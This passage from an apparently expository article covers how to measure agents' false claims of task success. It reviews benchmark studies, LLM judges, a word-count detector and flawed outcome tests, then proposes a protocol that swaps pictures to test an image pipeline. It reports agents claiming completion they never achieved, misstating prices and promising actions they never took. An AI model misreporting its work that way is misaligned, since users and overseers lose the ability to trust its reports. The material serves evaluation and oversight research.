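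In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the state, and so could contradict a false claim that the problem is fixed. This may be why false success was so rare there, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Telecom is the only such domain in the data, and it had only 15 false successes. Its tasks also involve troubleshooting devices rather than changing bookings and orders. Agents succeeded in 89% of telecom runs, compared with 78% in the other domains, so the remaining failures may be unusual.

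The phrase search may have missed some false claims in telecom. It includes words such as "refund" and "reservation" but none specific to phones, so "Your mobile data is working again" would not count as a claim of completion. Missed claims probably don't explain most of the gap, because the share would reach only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success. A better test would run the same tasks twice and let the customer check the state in only one of the runs.

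### How the denominator changes the rate

The same false successes can produce very different percentages. The airline and retail counts below follow from the percentages and the total of 616 false successes that Advani reports. The last row assumes that the agent claimed success in every successful run.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| False successes | 177 | 424 | 15 |
| Share of failed runs | 45% | 47% | 3% |
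| Share of all runs | 10% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Share of success claims | 11% | 12% | 0.4% |

In airline tasks, agents that failed claimed success 45% of the time, and about 10% of all customers received a false assurance. When an agent said the task was complete, the claim was false 11% of the time, or up to 15% if every ambiguous message is counted as a claim of success.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and claims success in 80 of those failures, while a second fails 500 and claims success in 200. As a share of failures, the second model looks more honest, because it claims success in 40% of them, compared with 80% for the first. But 29% of the second model's success claims are false, compared with 8% of the first's. A user who wants to know whether to trust the word "done" should prefer the first model, which fails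 less often.

### Claims against outcomes

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so identifying a claim does not depend on its wording. Programs then test whether the apps are in the right state. The published runs came from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished.

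Advani reports that 75.8% of the failures with a status were false successes. The paper's counts also allow a full table of claims against outcomes:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent wrote "success"** | 589 | 1,425 |
| **Agent wrote "fail"** | 0 | 454 |

Every report of failure was correct, but 71% of the success claims were false. This is much worse than the 11% for airline tasks, largely because these older agents failed so often. The table excludes a further 1,042 runs of the two designs that ended without any status.

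False successes in AppWorld often followed a series of calls that only read data. An agent might look through a payment history, change nothing and then write "success". False successes made up a larger share of failures on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%).

A table of this kind can also show that a system's reports carry no information. An independent developer gave a browser agent four simple web tasks and ran each task 20 times with each of two models. Of the 160 runs, 64 succeeded, 91 failed but ended with a success claim, and five reached the step limit without a conclusion. Every finished run ended with a success claim, so the claims did not show which runs had worked.

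The same developer also ended the session partway through the login task, which brought back the login page. One model then reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The test was small, and nobody else had repeated it when the developer published the results. But the contrast fits the tool-failure studies, in which agents reported obvious failures much more reliably than hidden ones.

### Completed tasks without a correct report

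The table also needs a row for runs without a report, because an agent may complete a task and then carry on. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. The agent receives a first-person picture at each step but isn't told when an action has worked. It has to end with a report, which a program compares with the hidden state of the house.

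Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 both completed and correctly reported 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B, which often ran out of steps without reporting anything. This happened in 201 of the 399 tasks it had completed. An evaluator who checked only the state of the house would have rated the two models about equal.

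Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. In 69.9% of its runs, its report contradicted the hidden state. Across the ten main models, 65–88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress on the task, so miscounting or a narrow miss can't explain them. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent may have misjudged the state of the house or simply used the report to end the run.

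Chen and colleagues then told the agents after each action whether an object was too far away or something was blocking the path. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points, and more than half of its runs still ended in a false report. The added signals described the agent's actions but not whether the lamp was on. Requiring agents to give a report may have caused some of the false reports, and all the tests took place in a simulator.

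### Language models as judges of the record

A developer who can't check the final state might ask a language model to read the record and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The AUROC scores measure how well each judge separated false successes from true ones, and 0.5 again means chance.

The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's final message. The same judge scored 0.576 with that message included. Supplying the official task specification, including the expected actions, gave 0.632.

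Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave failure scores 0.27–0.36 lower when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. This is probably partly right, but removing the final message helped only a little, and confident phrases earlier in the conversation may have had the same effect.

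Benchmark errors could also have lowered the scores, because a judge would lose points for correctly recognising a success that the database test had wrongly failed. Anthropic describes a possible case from tau2-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The loophole gave the customer a better solution than the expected one, but the run counted as a failure.

The judges' results on AppWorld are weaker evidence than Advani suggests. The best AUROC was 0.54, but the test consisted of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and all 200 tasks had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

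### A simple detector

Advani also trained a much simpler program to recognise false successes in tau2-bench. It counts words and pairs of words in the record, and a standard statistical classifier learns which ones distinguish false successes from true ones. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a language-model judge.

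The detector is useful for choosing which runs a person should check. The table shows what happens when it flags different shares of runs.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Flagged runs that are false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Suppose 1,000 runs end in either a true or a false success, and 70 of them are false, about the rate in Advani's data. If the detector flags 100 runs, a reviewer will find about 50 false successes and 50 false alarms, and will miss the other 20 false successes. Reviewing 100 runs is much less work than checking all 1,000, but it would be unsafe to automatically cancel or repeat the tasks the detector flags.

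According to Advani, the detector caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same share of runs. That comparison is biased against the judge. The precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the detector's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the better comparison.

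The detector also depends on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. One version's AUROC recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. The detector reads only the record, so it estimates whether a success claim is false without checking the database.

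### Right results from wrong procedures

An outcome check can miss serious faults in how a system reached its result. Suppose a user asks a pipeline to edit a private photograph without uploading it to any outside service. The edited photograph may be perfect even if the pipeline uploaded the original, and only the record of the pipeline's actions would show the upload.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such cases corrupt successes. They ran three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and checked each run for both the correct final state and procedural faults. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe the policy and the customer's data accurately, carry out the actions it claimed, respect the customer's wishes and answer direct questions. GPT-5 judged whether each run met these requirements, using the policy, the task's official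 solution and the full record of the run.

| | Retail: correct result | Retail: correct result and no violation | Airline: correct result | Airline: correct result and no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's reported successes contained at least one violation. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 outperformed Kimi-K2-Thinking on results alone but fell behind it when violations counted. In some violations, the agent gave the customer false prices or flight details, and in others it claimed to have done things it had not done. GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to do something after the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call. A database check can miss this if the promised change is not part of the expected final state.

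A success counts as "corrupt" whether the fault is an unanswered question or a forbidden refund, so the 27–78% range is not a rate of dangerous behaviour. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, but Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% of them. They did not do the same for the successes without a flagged violation, so the judge may have missed some violations.

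A language-model judge seems to work much better here than in Advani's study. One likely reason is that Cao and colleagues asked narrower questions. A judge given both a stated refund rule and the written policy can compare the two, whereas Advani's judges gave one verdict on the whole task. The studies also used different measures, and confirming flagged cases doesn't test how well a judge separates good runs from bad ones across all runs.

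Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. An evaluator can still check for procedural faults by prohibiting certain actions, such as uploading the private photograph, while accepting any permitted way of editing it.

### Faulty outcome checks

An outcome check is reliable only if its test is sound. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which hidden tests decide whether an agent's code is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These were some of the hardest problems for the model, so the percentage does not apply to the whole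 set, but the 82 flawed problems still make up about 16% of it.

In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the fault but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not include.

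OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, which human reviewers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark.

Both faults distort the measured rate of false success. Suppose a system makes 1,000 success claims, of which 900 are true. If the test rejects 5% of correct results and accepts 20% of wrong ones, it will report 125 false successes. That total is fairly close to the actual 100, but 45 of the 125 flagged claims were true, and the test missed 20 false ones. Evaluators therefore need to check individual cases even when the overall rate looks plausible.

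Simple scoring errors can have large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a scoring program that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after corrections and a switch to a less restrictive agent framework.

### What the record adds

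Reading the record of a failed run can show whether the agent or the test was at fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends including the grader's input, scoring rules and decision in the record. Without them, an evaluator might know that a picture of a rabbit failed but not whether the grader received the right file. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the records of 40 cybersecurity tasks to check that an evaluation worked as intended.

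For an image pipeline, the record can also show whether the coordinating model received the picture, or any information about it, before writing the caption. To find out whether the model used what it received, an evaluator has to change the picture and see whether the caption changes.

### A protocol for an image pipeline

The following protocol combines methods from these studies with suggested additions, which are marked "proposed."

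1. **Write the success condition before the run.** For the rabbit, it could be "exactly one rabbit, with four visible ears". Two people should be able to apply the condition separately and reach the same verdict. It also needs a rule for difficult cases, such as partly hidden ears.
2. **Hide the scoring from the pipeline.** The coordinating model receives the user's full request but not the checklist or the verdict, as in VIGIL. The hidden checklist must not add requirements that the user never made.
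3. **Test the outcome check.** Anthropic recommends trying it on a solution known to be correct. *Proposed:* also try it on pictures with known faults, such as a two-eared rabbit and a four-eared cat, to find out whether the check is too weak.
4. **Record the claim as data.** Save the exact reply and everything the coordinating model received. *Proposed:* someone who has not seen the picture classifies the reply as a success claim, an honest report of failure or neither.
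5. **Inspect the final image.** People or a separate verifier apply the success condition to the delivered picture. *Proposed:* they should not see the caption, because confident wording might influence them as it apparently influenced Advani's judges.
6. **Repeat the test.** Use many requests and several attempts at each. If 20 attempts produce no false success, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%. It also helps to spread the attempts over several days. When the browser developer ran the same login task in eight sessions with an older model, the rate of false success ranged from 10% to 60%.
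7. **Tabulate claims against outcomes.** Include runs without a claim, and report false successes as a share of failures, of all runs and of success claims. *Proposed:* make separate tables for runs in which the picture did and did not return to the coordinating model.
8. **Swap the picture.** *Proposed:* replace the picture before it reaches the coordinating model, change nothing else, and compare the replies.

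The swap needs at least three pictures: a four-eared rabbit, a two-eared rabbit and a blank image. The evaluator collects many replies for each picture because a language model's wording varies between attempts. The table shows the share of replies that claim success in three pipelines, using invented results.

| Picture supplied | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Pipeline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | 98% | 98% | 96% |
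| Rabbit with two ears | 98% | 97% | 8% |
| Blank image | 98% | 4% | 1% |

Pipeline A makes the same claim whatever the picture shows, so its captions are unverified. Pipeline B's claims change when the image is blank but not when the ears are missing. A test with only a blank image would wrongly suggest that B checks its pictures against the request. Pipeline C's claims depend on the number of ears, though it still claims success for 8% of the two-eared rabbits.

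The substitute pictures should have the same format, size and kind of file name as the original. Otherwise, the coordinating model might react to those differences instead of the ears. The test should also include requests for ordinary rabbits, because a model that always complained about two-eared rabbits would look like C without comparing the picture with the request.

Developers can run this test on their own pipelines, but users of a finished product usually can't change what passes between its components. The swap may also be impossible when a single model produces both the picture and the text, because replacing the image file would leave the model's internal state unchanged. Outsiders can still measure false success by comparing the delivered pictures with their captions.
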